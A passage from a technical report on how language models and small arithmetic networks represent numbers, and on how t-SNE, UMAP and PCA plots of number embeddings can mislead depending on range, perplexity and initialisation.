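The network with ordinary attention used a method like the one Nanda and colleagues had described. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Clock because it adds angles, like adding hours on a clock face. The other network used a method they call the Pizza, which averages the vectors for a and b to get the point halfway between them, inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre, so the network can compute the answer from the slice that contains the point.

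The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network's score for the right answer therefore depends on how far apart a and b are, which in the Clock it does not. In symbols, with w = 2πk/59, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

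This difference let the team distinguish the two methods. On each of the main circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. The team could not have told the methods apart from the embedding plots alone, because both methods start from the same circle.

Zhong and colleagues also found circles that contributed little. The network with fixed attention had three main circles and three companион circles. The main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, while the companions alone gave 16.7%. The team suspects that the companions helped early in training with pairs that the main circles handle badly, then lost their importance but stayed visible. The numbers 0 and 1 were 17, 3 and 15 places apart on the three main circles, so whether consecutive numbers look close depends on which circle one plots.

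In some networks trained on modular addition, the embeddings formed lines or looping curves, with no circle in any plane. This happened more often in deeper networks and in those with weak attention. A plot without a circle is not enough to conclude that a network has failed to learn modular addition.

### Ordinary addition and the number line

Ordinary addition has no wrap-round, so the numbers can't be swapped with one another as freely. For example, multiplying every number by 12 turns 57 + 12 = 69 into 684 + 144 = 828, which is outside the table's range. Ordinary addition therefore gives a network some information about order.

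Liu and colleagues show how this could produce a number line, using a toy network that adds the two embeddings together and passes the result to a decoder. Since 5 + 9 = 6 + 8, the network can get the first sum right for free after learning the second, provided that

E(5) + E(9) = E(6) + E(8),

where E(a) is the embedding of a. Likewise, 56 + 58 = 57 + 57 leads to

E(58) − E(57) = E(57) − E(56).

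If this holds for every number, all the steps are equal and the embeddings form an evenly spaced line, with 57 next to 58. For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts that training on about 40% of the 55 possible sums will start to force the embeddings into a line. Trained networks showed a transition at about the same point.

However, the toy network has an advantage because its designers built the addition of embeddings into it. A transformer can combine the numbers in other ways.

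Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a transformer called Arithmetic-GPT on a wider range of arithmetic. It has about 10 million parameters and learned from one million equations such as 30 × 0.79 − 261 × 0.83 = −192.93. The values ran from 0 to 300. The team wanted to know whether learning to calculate expected values was enough to make a model's representations resemble human judgements about money and risk, so they made the numbers about as frequent as they are in everyday life. In the distribution they used, values near 1 occur about 78 times as often as values near 100.

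After training, the researchers took the final-layer vectors for values from −300 to 300 and reduced them to one dimension with multidimensional scaling. This method puts any set of vectors on a line, even vectors that form a circle, so only their order and spacing are informative. Large positive numbers were closer together than small ones, and negative numbers showed the same pattern in mirror image. The best-fitting curve for the positive values was roughly proportional to x^0.42. On that curve, the gap between 57 and 58 is about an eighth of the gap between 1 and 2, which is milder compression than on a logarithmic scale.

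The real positions jumped in places instead of following the curve smoothly, and Zhu and colleagues caution that smooth formulas from human psychology may not apply directly to the model. They did not trace the cause of the jumps. A jump matters more than the overall shape for judging whether 57 is close to 58, because it could separate two consecutive numbers.

The compression depended on the training data. In an appendix, the team repeated the projection for a model trained on evenly distributed numbers and for two models trained on equations with corrupted answers. All three showed less of the human-like distortion. One possible reason is that common numbers receive more updates during training, which could push them further apart, but the experiments do not test this.

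An uneven number scale does not mean that a model learned arithmetic poorly. The model trained on everyday number frequencies had a compressed scale, but on problems with evenly distributed numbers it gave the correct answer an average probability of 94%, compared with 83% for the model trained on evenly distributed numbers.

The paper uses an untrained copy of Arithmetic-GPT only as a baseline for predicting human choices. On the largest set of risky choices, the untrained model's vectors explained 21% of the variation, compared with 71% for the model trained on everyday frequencies and 69% for the one trained on evenly distributed numbers. The paper does not plot the untrained vectors. Doing so would have been useful because some features of the published plot might come from how the model processes its input. For example, the minus sign alone could separate negative values from positive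 ones.

### How tokens change what addition teaches

Arithmetic-GPT had to learn several operations at once, while Fu and colleagues trained models only on addition. Their results show that how a tokenizer splits numbers can matter more than the sums themselves.

In the nine-digit task, each token holds up to three digits. To add 412,657 and 231,958, the network must compute 657 + 958 = 1,615, write 615 and carry 1. The next chunk is 412 + 231 + 1 = 644. Although the task is ordinary addition, each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1000, including any carry. Representing numbers on a circle works well for this if the circle's period divides 1000, as 2, 5 and 10 do. The networks also used the same table for embeddings and output rows, so training them to produce the right output token directly changed the embeddings.

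The three-digit task included only sums up to 999, so no sum wrapped around. The roughly 500,000 such equations are equally consistent with addition modulo 1000, 1111 or any other number above 999. The equations therefore give no evidence for a particular period, or for a circle rather than a line.

This would explain why only the nine-digit networks developed the same structure in every run. Probes could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from the nine-digit networks' embeddings, but were close to chance on the three-digit networks. The three-digit results also depended on the optimiser, the rule for updating weights from errors. With Muon, the embeddings contained strong waves, but their periods did not line up with 2, 5 or 10. With AdamW, one network generalised abruptly after training on 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, while another never fully learned even its training sums.

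Besides using different tokens, these two tasks differ because one has much longer numbers and far more possible sums. To remove these differences, the team also trained networks on six-digit addition with two tokenizers, one that split numbers into three-digit chunks and one that gave most numbers a single token. Only the network with three-digit chunks developed the periodic structure.

They also changed the base in which they wrote the numbers. Remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 were readable in base 10, and remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 were readable in base 15, but none were readable in base 16. They attribute this to 10 and 15 each being the product of two different primes, which lets a network split the task into two smaller circular ones. 16 is a power of 2, so the task doesn't split this way. Even if this explanation is incomplete, a network that groups numbers by last digit may have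 learned a pattern in how we write numbers rather than anything about their size.

### Why a spike in the spectrum is not enough

Researchers often look for circles with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the embeddings vary with each period as the numbers increase. A tall spike at period 10 suggests that numbers with the same last digit resemble one another. Fu and colleagues prove that such a spike is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to separate the last digits.

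Their proof uses embeddings with a single coordinate:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n with its last digit removed).

A controls how far apart the last digits are, and B controls how far apart the tens are. The strength of the wave at period 10 depends only on A. Fu and colleagues plot two cases for the numbers 0 to 999, both with A = 5.

With B = 0.03, the number 57 sits at 5 × 7 + 0.03 × 5 = 35.15. The numbers 47 and 67 are only 0.03 away, and 58 is 5 away. Numbers form ten tight groups by last digit, and a linear probe separates the groups almost perfectly.

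With B = 31, the number 57 moves to 190. Its nearest neighbours are 61, 60, 58 and 56, and 67 is 31 away. The last digits are well mixed along the line, and the best linear probe barely beats guessing. The spike at period 10 is exactly as tall as before. A t-SNE plot of the first set would group numbers by last digit, while a plot of the second would place numbers of similar size together.

Trained networks can also have a strong wave at period 10 without separating numbers by their last digit. Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network on ordinary text and scored their probes on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For remainders modulo 10, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, had a stronger wave at period 10 but scored about 0, because its embeddings varied so much within each group of last digits that the groups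 overlapped. The optimiser also affected the transformer's score, which was 85 with Muon and 72 with AdamW, although the spectra were nearly the same.

Spikes can appear even when a model learns nothing about how numbers relate. Counts of how often each number occurs in text have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people write round numbers more often. When the team replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to those counts, the embeddings still developed the spikes, but the probes did no better than chance. The network trained on the original text also learned six-digit and nine-digit addition much faster in later training than the one trained on the scrambled text. Separable groups therefore accompany an arithmetic advantage that spikes alone do not provide, though scrambling the text may also have damaged other useful knowledge.

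A network can arrange numbers along a line and still fail every linear probe for remainders. On a perfectly even number line, the last digits cycle from 0 to 9, so no linear probe can separate them, even though 57 sits right next to 58. The networks trained on three-digit addition may therefore have a number line despite their poor probe scores. The good scores on nine-digit addition also don't show that 57 is closer to 58 than to 12.

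## How the range of numbers changes the plot

A plot of 0 to 9 and a plot of 0 to 999 can look very different even if both use the same model's vectors for the numbers they share. A wider range gives each number more potential neighbours and changes the size of the perplexity relative to the number of points. It may also include numbers with more digits or tokens, or numbers beyond those the model saw in training.

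### The same vectors in three ranges

Suppose a model gives every whole number n this vector:

(n/500, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/100), sin(2πn/100)).

The first coordinate places n on an evenly spaced number line. The next two place it on a circle according to its last digit, and the final two place it on another circle according to its last two digits. This simplifies the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe, and the relative sizes of its parts are illustrative.

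The squared distance between two numbers depends only on their difference d:

(d/500)² + 4 sin²(πd/10) + 4 sin²(πd/100).

| Difference | From the line | From the last-digit circle | From the two-digit circle | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0000 | 0.3820 | 0.0039 | 0.3859 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.3820 | 0.3113 | 0.6936 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.3820 | 0.3824 |
| 100 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0 | 0.0400 |
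| 200 | 0.1600 | 0 | 0 | 0.1600 |
| 300 | 0.3600 | 0 | 0 | 0.3600 |

In the range 0–9, the nearest number to 0 is 1, at a distance of 0.386, and the next nearest is 9, at 0.694. A t-SNE plot would probably show the digits in counting order around a ring or horseshoe, with the widest gap between 9 and 0.

In the range 0–99, the nearest numbers to 50 are 40 and 60, at a distance of 0.382, followed closely by 49 and 51, at 0.386. Every number now has four close neighbours, two of them one step away and two ten steps away. Even 0 has four (1, 10, 90 and 99), because both circles wrap round. These links form a grid whose opposite edges join, like the surface of a doughnut. Such a surface can't lie flat without a cut or a fold, so t-SNE would have to separate some pairs of neighbours. The plot would tend to show patches in which successive numbers differ by one along some paths and by ten along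 others.

In the range 0–999, the nearest numbers to 50 are 150, 250 and 350, at distances of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.36. The next nearest are 40 and 60, and 49 and 51 are farther away than both. A plot would tend to show many short chains of numbers with the same last two digits, such as 50, 150, 250, up to 950.

The distance between 50 and 51 is the same in the last two ranges, but the wider range adds numbers that are closer to 50 than 51 is. The answer to the report's opening question doesn't change either, because 57 is at a squared distance of 0.386 from 58 and 7.91 from 12 whatever else is in the plot. However, a reader who looks only at the numbers beside 57 would find 47, 56, 58 and 67 in one plot and 157, 257 and 357 in the other, and might conclude that the model no longer represented 57 and 58 as related.

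Leaving numbers out of a range also changes which neighbours are available. Cacioli covered the range from 1 to 1,000 with 26 numbers. Of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards, 16 end in 0, and the exception is 15. On the example vectors, those 16 would share one position on the last-digit circle, so the circle would be almost invisible. Cacioli planned to search for periodic patterns only if smooth curves fitted the distances poorly, which never happened. The 26 numbers suit a study of magnitude over this range, but they include no two consecutive numbers above 10, so they can't directly show how close 57 is to 58.

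### Perplexity and the number of points

Adding points also means that a fixed perplexity covers a smaller share of the data. The *Parameter guide* for openTSNE, another Python library for t-SNE, explains that a perplexity of 30 covers about a third of 100 points, enough to show their overall structure quite well. With 10,000 points, the same setting will probably show the overall structure poorly, and the guide suggests a value such as 500. scikit-learn's documentation also says that larger data sets usually need a higher perplexity, but it suggests values between 5 and 50.

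The example vectors show how this affects a single number. In the range 0–99 at perplexity 30, the number 50 gets a bandwidth of about 0.68, and 51 and 60 each get a probability of about 0.09. In the range 0–999 at the same perplexity, so many numbers are close to 50 that its bandwidth shrinks to about 0.37. The probability of 51 halves, while 150 gets 0.15, more than three times as much as 51. Raising the perplexity to 300 increases the bandwidth to about 0.76, and 150 then gets only about a third more than 51. It still ranks above 51 because changing the perplexity cannot reverse the order of two distances from the same point.

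Skrodzki, Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning the perplexity for and computing sampling-based t-SNE embeddings*, argue for keeping perplexity proportional to the number of points. They took random samples of different sizes from large data sets, including 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and found that the plots stayed similar if they reduced the perplexity in proportion to the sample size. The reasoning is that a random sample thins every neighbourhood by the same factor. If a point has 90 others within a certain distance and we keep a tenth of the data, about 9 remain, so a tenth of the perplexity covers roughly the same region.

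Widening a range of numbers is different from taking a larger random sample. On an evenly spaced number line, going from 0–99 to 0–999 adds nothing near 57, so the perplexity should stay the same. Raising it from 30 to 300 would blur differences in distance, because for a number in the middle of the range, a number 30 steps away would get about 92% of the weight of the next number. In the example vectors, however, the wider range puts new numbers right beside the old ones, so scaling the perplexity makes sense.

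Whether to fix the perplexity or scale it with the number of points therefore depends on the layout, which the plot is supposed to reveal, so it is safer to make one plot each way. The usual formulas for choosing the perplexity are little help with so few points. Skrodzki and colleagues cite a rule of one hundredth of the number of points, which gives a perplexity of 10 for 1,000 numbers but only 1 for 100 numbers. At a perplexity of 1, each number effectively has one neighbour.

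### Why PCA plots change for a different reason

PCA has no perplexity setting, but its axes are the directions of greatest variation, and a wider range can change those. In the range 0–999, the line coordinate of the example vectors accounts for 14% of the variance, and the two circles account for the rest. In the range 0–9,999, the circles stay the same size but the line is ten times as long, so it accounts for 94%. A PCA plot of the widest range would look like a number line, while a t-SNE plot of the same vectors would still tend to put 50 beside 150.

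*Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* (Wennberg and Henter, 2024) contains two PCA plots that cover different ranges of numbers. Both use the input embeddings of eight versions of ALBERT, a text-reading model, which differ in size and length of training. The first plot shows the numerals 0 to 20 and the words "zero" to "twenty". Numerals and words form two long, separate clusters, and in both the values mostly increase in the same direction. The numbers above 10 are bunched together, and 0 and 20 are out of place.

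When the team plotted the numbers from 1 to 100 without the words, the rough line became a horseshoe. Large numbers were closer together than small ones, which the researchers take as a hint of a logarithmic scale. Numbers that are round or can be halved many times lay nearer the middle of the plot, as did 25 and 75, and the number 100 stood out most.

The wider plot may explain why 20 is displaced in the narrower one. Among the numbers from 0 to 20, it looks like a stray point, but the plot of 1 to 100 shows that round numbers in general lie away from the main curve. The comparison is imperfect because the narrower plot's axes also reflect the number words. Neither plot is a t-SNE plot, so a number that appears between two others may not be close to them in the full space.

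### Where digits and tokens change

Some breaks in a plot occur at particular numbers. The nearly straight line that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J covers only 0–99. When they ran PCA on 0–360, the first component jumped sharply at 100, and they concluded that the model represents three-digit numbers in a different space. They limited their study of addition to two-digit numbers partly for this reason. The 0–99 plot alone gives no sign that 99 and 100 might be further apart than 98 and 99.

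The range also changed how the distance between the same vectors grew with the difference between their numbers. For the numbers 0 to 9, distance increased roughly in proportion to the difference. For 0 to 99, it still increased, but more and more slowly, and numbers ten apart had noticeably similar vectors, a repeating pattern that the range 0 to 9 is too short to show.

Adding even one number to the range can matter. When Kantamneni and Tegmark applied a Fourier transform to 360 numbers, they found a wave of period 2, which separates odd from even numbers. They could no longer identify that wave with 361 numbers, because a Fourier transform tests only waves that fit a whole number of times into the range. Waves of period 2, 5 and 10 fit exactly into 360 numbers but not into 361. GPT-J still had the odd–even pattern, and their later experiments confirmed that the model uses it.

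Levy and Geva found a similar break in Llama 3 8B. They used PCA to plot the hidden states for all numbers from 0 to 999 at layer 2. The points formed two half circles, a small one for 0–99 at the edge of a larger one for the other numbers. In each half circle, the numbers increased clockwise. The consecutive numbers 99 and 100 are therefore on different half circles.

The number of tokens can't explain either break, because GPT-J and Llama 3 both encode 99 and 100 as one token each. The models may have picked up the digit count, or the breaks may arise because two-digit and three-digit numbers tend to occur in different contexts. Cacioli's measurements suggest that such breaks are real but smaller than the effect of a number's size. Digit count on its own explained 8–15% of the variation in distances between hidden states, compared with 55–63% for the logarithm of the number.

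A wide range can also hide a pattern that runs throughout it. In the plot of 0–999, the hundreds digit dominates both axes. To remove its influence, Levy and Geva grouped the numbers by tens digit, so that 101 and 406 fell into the same group, and averaged the vectors in each group. The ten averages formed a circle in order of the tens digit. The plot of these averages uses layer 5, so the layer may also account for some of the difference.

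In other cases, the number of tokens per number changes within the plotted range. For GPT-J, a plot of 0–400 would pass the single-token limit of 361 and mix numbers that have their own embedding with numbers split into several tokens. Mistral 7B uses one token per digit, so the digit count and the token count change together at 10, 100 and 1,000, and a break in the plot at one of these points could come from either change.

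### When the available tokens are mostly years

Above a certain size, many models have tokens for only some numbers, and the selection is far from random. The blog post *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings* plots the input embeddings of BERT, an early text-reading model with about 30,000 tokens. In a follow-up on a newer model, Rami, in *ModernBERT's context-free embeddings*, compares how many numbers have their own token in each:

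| Number of digits | Possible digit strings | Tokens in BERT | Tokens in ModernBERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 258 | 877 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 304 | 197 |

Most four-digit tokens in both models are years from recent centuries. In BERT's t-SNE and UMAP plots, these years form a long curve. Tokens such as "70s", "80s" and "90s" lie near the corresponding years. A smaller group of four-digit tokens, mostly round numbers such as 1000, 1500 and 5000, lies closer to the three-digit numbers. In the UMAP plot, the one-digit and two-digit numbers form another nearly linear group, and the three-digit numbers split roughly by whether they start with 1.

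The curve of years could equally reflect BERT's knowledge of quantity or the use of these numbers as dates. Text about 1998 shares people, events and topics with text about 1999, so the two tokens could have similar vectors even if the model had learned nothing about quantity. The position of "80s" near the years of that decade fits the date explanation, because 80 is numerically far from 1985. In a plot of "all BERT's numbers up to 9,999", most of the upper range would be dates.

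The post fitted each projection to BERT's whole vocabulary, not just the numbers. The two PCA axes therefore describe variation among all 30,000 tokens, and the numbers appear as a small clump at the edge of a large cloud. The years look roughly like a line there too, but a much more scattered one. t-SNE and UMAP show the number groups more clearly because they depend on near neighbours, and a number's near neighbours are mostly other numbers. ModernBERT's three plots look broadly similar, even though its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, including many more three-digit numbers.

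### Negative numbers and decimals

A range can also include negative numbers or decimals. Davies, Nzoyem and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, using seven commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI. These models turn a whole piece of text into one vector, mainly for search, so the results do not come from models trained on arithmetic.

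The team argued that numbers differ along only one dimension, so their vectors should ideally lie along one line. To check for this, they tried to recover each number from its vector with a linear model, compared the first principal component with the numbers, and measured how much of the variance that component explained.

For positive decimals between 0 and 1, the linear model recovered the numbers with an R² (the share of the variation in the numbers that it explained) of at least 0.95 for every model's vectors, at every precision from one to twenty decimal places. But the first principal component always explained less than 40% of the variance in the vectors, and at most 20% in the Google and OpenAI models. This share generally fell as the number of decimal places grew. Part of the fall could come from the growing number of distinct values, because there are 11 one-decimal numbers from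 0 to 1 but 101 two-decimal numbers.

The results varied more in other ranges. With decimals between −1 and 1, R² fell as low as 0.85 in an older OpenAI model, and the first component's share rose as high as 55% in one Voyage model. With positive and negative whole numbers of up to twenty digits, R² for Google's model fell to 0.48.

The example vectors suggest that the variation outside the first component, which Davies and colleagues describe as noise, can carry useful information. In the range 0–999, a linear model can recover every number exactly from the first coordinate, although that coordinate accounts for only 14% of the variance. The other 86% encodes the last two digits, which are useful for arithmetic. A low share of variance for the first component shows that the vectors do not lie along a single line, but it does not show that the remaining variation is meaningless.

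A high R² is also less impressive when the range is wide. If the numbers are spread evenly and R² is 0.95, the typical error is about 6% of the range. That is roughly 0.6 for numbers from 0 to 9 but 65 for numbers from 0 to 999, which is far too large to tell 57 from 58.

Negative numbers had the clearest effect on the team's PCA plots. For the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, the first component roughly followed their order. For −1,000 to 1,000, the first component mostly showed the sign, and the second showed magnitude. In such a plot, −1 and 1 lie on opposite sides, although they differ by only 2. The model embeds each number separately, so adding the negative numbers changed the plot's axes but not the embeddings of the positive numbers.

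The team also plotted random samples from ranges of up to 10 million, and at large magnitudes neither of the first two components followed the size of the numbers. In a sample of 1,000 numbers from 0 to 10 million, each number is on average about 10,000 away from the next. Plots like these can show how a model arranges large numbers overall, but they contain almost no consecutive pairs.

### Numbers the model never saw

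Suppose someone trains a small model from a random start on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with a separate token for every number up to 999. Training changes the embeddings of 0 to 99. The sums go up to 198, so the numbers from 100 to 198 appear only as answers. If each equation ends with the answer and the model has separate input and output tables, these answers shape the output rows for 100 to 198 but give their input embeddings no training signal. The input embedding of 500 gets no training signal either.

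A plot of all 1,000 embeddings would then consist mostly of random vectors. If training used weight decay, the unused embeddings would also shrink towards zero and end up close to one another in Euclidean distance, so t-SNE might draw them as one compact group. The numbers 500 and 900 would then look related because the model had learned nothing about either.

This model has no access to the digits, so a break at 100 must come from the training data rather than from the third digit. A model that reads digits one at a time could have a break at 100 for either reason. Training it on numbers from 0 to 149 would help separate the two, since an effect of digit count should still appear at 100 and an effect of the training range should move to 150.

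Published plots sometimes include numbers outside the range of a model's training inputs. For example, Zhu and colleagues plotted Arithmetic-GPT's vectors for numbers down to −300, although its training inputs started at 0.

For general language models, the boundary is more gradual. Cacioli counted about six million mentions of the numbers 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents, and found that frequency fell steadily as the numbers grew. On the fitted curve, 10 is about 35 times as common as 1,000, so a model has seen both but has had far more chances to learn about 10. If a plot looks less orderly among large numbers, one possible reason is that the model had less text to learn them from.

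### How to compare ranges

The following procedure keeps these effects apart as far as possible.

1. Extract the vectors once, for every whole number in the widest range, with the same prompt, layer and token position. Reuse them in every plot. If PCA comes before t-SNE, fit it once on the widest range, because fitting it again for each range would change the vectors. With cosine distance, subtract the same average vector each time or none at all.

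2. Plot nested ranges such as 0–9, 0–99 and 0–999. Add a range that ends shortly after a boundary, such as 0–120, to see whether 100 follows on from 99.

3. Use matching starting positions. Skrodzki and colleagues ran PCA on the full data set and started each smaller plot from the relevant part of that layout. Without this step, two plots may differ only because they started differently.

4. Make two versions of each wider plot, one with the perplexity unchanged and one with it scaled to the number of points. For 0–99 and 0–999, this could mean a perplexity of 5 for the smaller range, and both 5 and 50 for the larger. The ten digits need a lower value, such as 3. If 57 keeps the same neighbours at a perplexity of 5, the extra numbers probably lie elsewhere, as on a number line. If 157 and 257 appear beside it, they have probably joined its neighbourhood in the full space.

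5. Colour the same layout three times: by value, by last digit and by digit count. On the example vectors for 0–999, colouring by value would show each short string running from low to high. Colouring by last digit would give each string a single colour. Colouring by digit count would mark only the first number in each string, which would show that digit count had not produced the strings.

6. Use a different symbol for numbers outside the training range, and another for numbers that the model saw only as answers. Mark numbers that span several tokens as well. If a group in the plot consists entirely of one symbol, check what those numbers have in common in the training data or the tokenizer before treating the group as evidence about numerical size.

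## False patterns and the controls that expose them

A gap, a group or a ring in a plot of numbers can come from t-SNE itself. Mathematicians have proved theorems about several of its errors. The theorems are about points in general, but each error has a recognisable form in a number plot.

### Groups that look further apart than they are

Adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's neighbour probabilities unchanged. Each term exp(−d²/2σ²) becomes exp(−C/2σ²) × exp(−d²/2σ²), and the extra factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

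t-SNE can produce the same plot from sets of number vectors with very different relative distances. On an evenly spaced number line, 57 is 1 unit from 58 and 45 units from 12. If each number also has its own component, of the same length for every number and at right angles to everything else, every squared distance grows by the same amount. When that amount is 10,000, the two distances become 100.0 and 109.7. The number 12 is then only about 10% farther from 57 than 58 is, rather than 45 times as far, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same layouts as before.

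*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that t-SNE can produce the same plot from well-separated groups and from barely separated ones. The paper measures separation with the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means tight, distant groups, and 0 means no separation. For any data set divided into groups of at least two points, the paper shows how to build a second data set whose score is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's. At every perplexity, t-SNE has the same possible final layouts for both data sets. In one of the paper's examples, t-SNE draws two clear clusters from points that are all nearly the same distance apart.

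In this kind of false pattern, the plot keeps the order of every point's neighbours but distorts the distances. If 58 was the nearest number to 57 in the full space, it still is in the plot, but the plot doesn't show how much closer 58 is than the other numbers. A wide gap between the odd and even numbers could therefore mean that parity is the main difference between the vectors or that it barely affects them. Comparing the average distances within and between the two groups in the full space shows which is true.

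t-SNE can also place a point that belongs between groups inside one of them. De Bodt and colleagues warn that in plots of human genomes, a person with ancestors from two populations may appear inside one population's cluster. Similarly, a number such as 100, which might resemble both round two-digit numbers and other three-digit numbers, could end up inside one group.

Because t-SNE ignores any constant added to every squared distance, it can also filter out some random noise, which in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to each squared distance. Running PCA first means the constant no longer cancels exactly, but Bergam and colleagues still found that data with very different separation produced similar plots.

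### Layouts that depend on tiny differences

When all the distances between points are nearly equal, a t-SNE plot depends on tiny differences among them. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the squared distances by about 1%. They found that different changes of this size could produce very different plots, but they chose the changes deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens. The distances in an untrained embedding table also vary by only about 1%, and any groups in its plot come from chance.

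A single extra point can also make t-SNE merge real groups. In one experiment, t-SNE separated 400 points drawn from two groups in 2,000 dimensions. Adding one point at the average of all the others merged the two groups in the t-SNE plot but hardly changed the PCA plot. In so many dimensions, independent points at distance r from the average are about 1.4r from one another, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of almost every other point, and t-SNE assigned it much of their neighbour probability.

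An unused token could create a false pattern in a number plot. If weight decay has shrunk its embedding towards zero and the other embeddings are centred near zero, it may be the nearest neighbour of many numbers it is unrelated to. The sign of this is that the plot changes completely when one number is removed.

### Outliers that disappear

t-SNE gives every point some near neighbours, however isolated it is. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the gap between it and the other points, divided by the width of the others. They prove that no layout at which t-SNE comes to rest can show a value above about 3.27 when there are many points, even if the true value is in the thousands. In their experiments it seldom exceeded 0.2.

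One test used financial records for 5,050 users, of whom 50 had committed fraud. PCA kept most of the fraudulent users apart from the rest, but t-SNE mixed them in with the others. So if one number has an unusual vector, as 100 seemed to have in the ALBERT models, a t-SNE plot may place it among the other numbers. A number that stands apart in the PCA plot but not in the t-SNE plot is worth checking in the full vector space.

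### Rings torn open and lines bent round

Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, ran t-SNE on 1,000 random points from a circle. They used van der Maaten's Python code with a random start and its default settings, including a perplexity of 30, except that early exaggeration lasted for 500 of the 1,000 steps. The final plot kept most neighbours together but tore the circle into an open curve. The data were already two-dimensional, so the circle itself would have been a perfect plot. They add that other settings easily produce a closed loop.

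UMAP has the same problem. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) reports that the random seed affects whether some loops appear open or closed in UMAP plots of cells from a small worm.

A torn ring of numbers looks much like a number line. Repeating the run from different random starting positions can help tell them apart. A true line should usually end at the same numbers each time, such as 0 and 99, while an evenly spaced ring can tear anywhere. But if the ring has one slightly wider gap, it may keep tearing there.

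The opposite mistake is to read a bent line as a ring. MDS, including its special case PCA, can produce horseshoes that de Bodt and colleagues describe as not scientifically meaningful. The horseshoe in the PCA plot of ALBERT's numbers is therefore weak evidence that the largest numbers bend back towards the smallest. De Bodt and colleagues suggest checking for a loop in the full space with persistent homology, which links points within a growing radius of one another and records the range of radii over which each hole persists.

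Tears also raise the question of whether t-SNE is reproducible, which for Calder and colleagues means that fresh samples from the same source give similar plots, especially as the samples grow. In their one-dimensional case, infinitely many layouts with cuts are as good as the smooth one. When the data have more dimensions than the plot, as they usually do, Calder and colleagues prove that the limiting objective has no minimum, because more cuts can always lower it. The proof uses layouts with exponentially many cuts, which they do not expect t-SNE to find. In practice, t-SNE tends to make only a few cuts. They leave open whether its layouts converge as the number of points grows, and if so, to what.

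These results assume that the number of points grows without limit while each point's neighbourhood shrinks, so they give no error rate for a plot of 100 numbers. Researchers also cannot draw a new sample of the whole numbers from 0 to 99, so the closest equivalent is to retrain the model from a different seed.

### Starting positions and perplexity

The positions of groups in a t-SNE plot depend heavily on where the points start. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, made 15,500 artificial points in 15 groups within three larger classes. From a random start, t-SNE showed the 15 groups but scattered the isolated ones, and their positions depended mostly on the random seed. Starting from a PCA layout showed the larger classes much more clearly and preserved near neighbours equally well.

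UMAP's reputation for preserving large-scale structure better than t-SNE also seems to come from its starting positions. *Statistical embedding* (2021) reports experiments by Kobak and Linderman in which UMAP with a random start preserved this structure as badly as t-SNE with a random start, while t-SNE with a PCA start did as well as UMAP with its usual start. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) attributes UMAP's dependence on its start to its later steps, which make local adjustments that cannot recover large-scale order that was missing at the start.

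If t-SNE starts from random positions, a number plot could show the groups for the 100s, 200s and 300s out of order even if they are in order in the full space.

Too high a perplexity can make a plot useless. Li and Mossel prove that if the perplexity is at least n − 1, where n is the number of points, the best layout puts every point in the same place. This happens because every other point then counts equally as a neighbour, so the probabilities contain no information. A plot of the ten digits therefore needs a perplexity below 9.

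They also prove a similar collapse for random points on a high-dimensional sphere: the best layout puts nearly all of them in a tiny area. The theorem assumes that every point has the same fixed bandwidth, which is not how people normally run t-SNE. At a perplexity of 30, the algorithm narrows the bandwidths until small differences in distance matter. In their 20-dimensional test, the points bunched together during early exaggeration but spread out afterwards.

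### What t-SNE gets right

The theorems that support t-SNE apply to data with well-separated groups. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved that t-SNE separates such groups if they are roughly spherical, and Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) proved that each group shrinks into a tight clump. Li and Mossel explain that both results cover the early exaggeration stage and use settings that differ from normal practice. The proofs multiply the attraction between points by a factor that grows with the number of points, whereas the usual factor is 12.

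Experiments with ordinary settings also support t-SNE. Li and Mossel plotted ten groups of 100 points whose centres were all equally far apart. They use this example to show that t-SNE can succeed where PCA fails, since ten groups can't all be equally far apart on PCA's two axes. If a model kept a separate cluster for each last digit, with no order among the clusters, t-SNE would be a better choice than PCA.

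Another of their tests is more relevant to the question about 57 and 58. They took 1,000 points from two opposite caps of a 20-dimensional sphere, and t-SNE correctly drew two groups. Within each group, however, it placed many points beside ones that had not been near them in the data. A number plot could likewise separate two-digit from three-digit numbers correctly and still show the wrong numbers near 57.

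The theorems therefore imply that well-separated groups in the vectors should produce groups in the plot, but they don't justify inferring such separation from the plot alone.

### Ten digits in a ring

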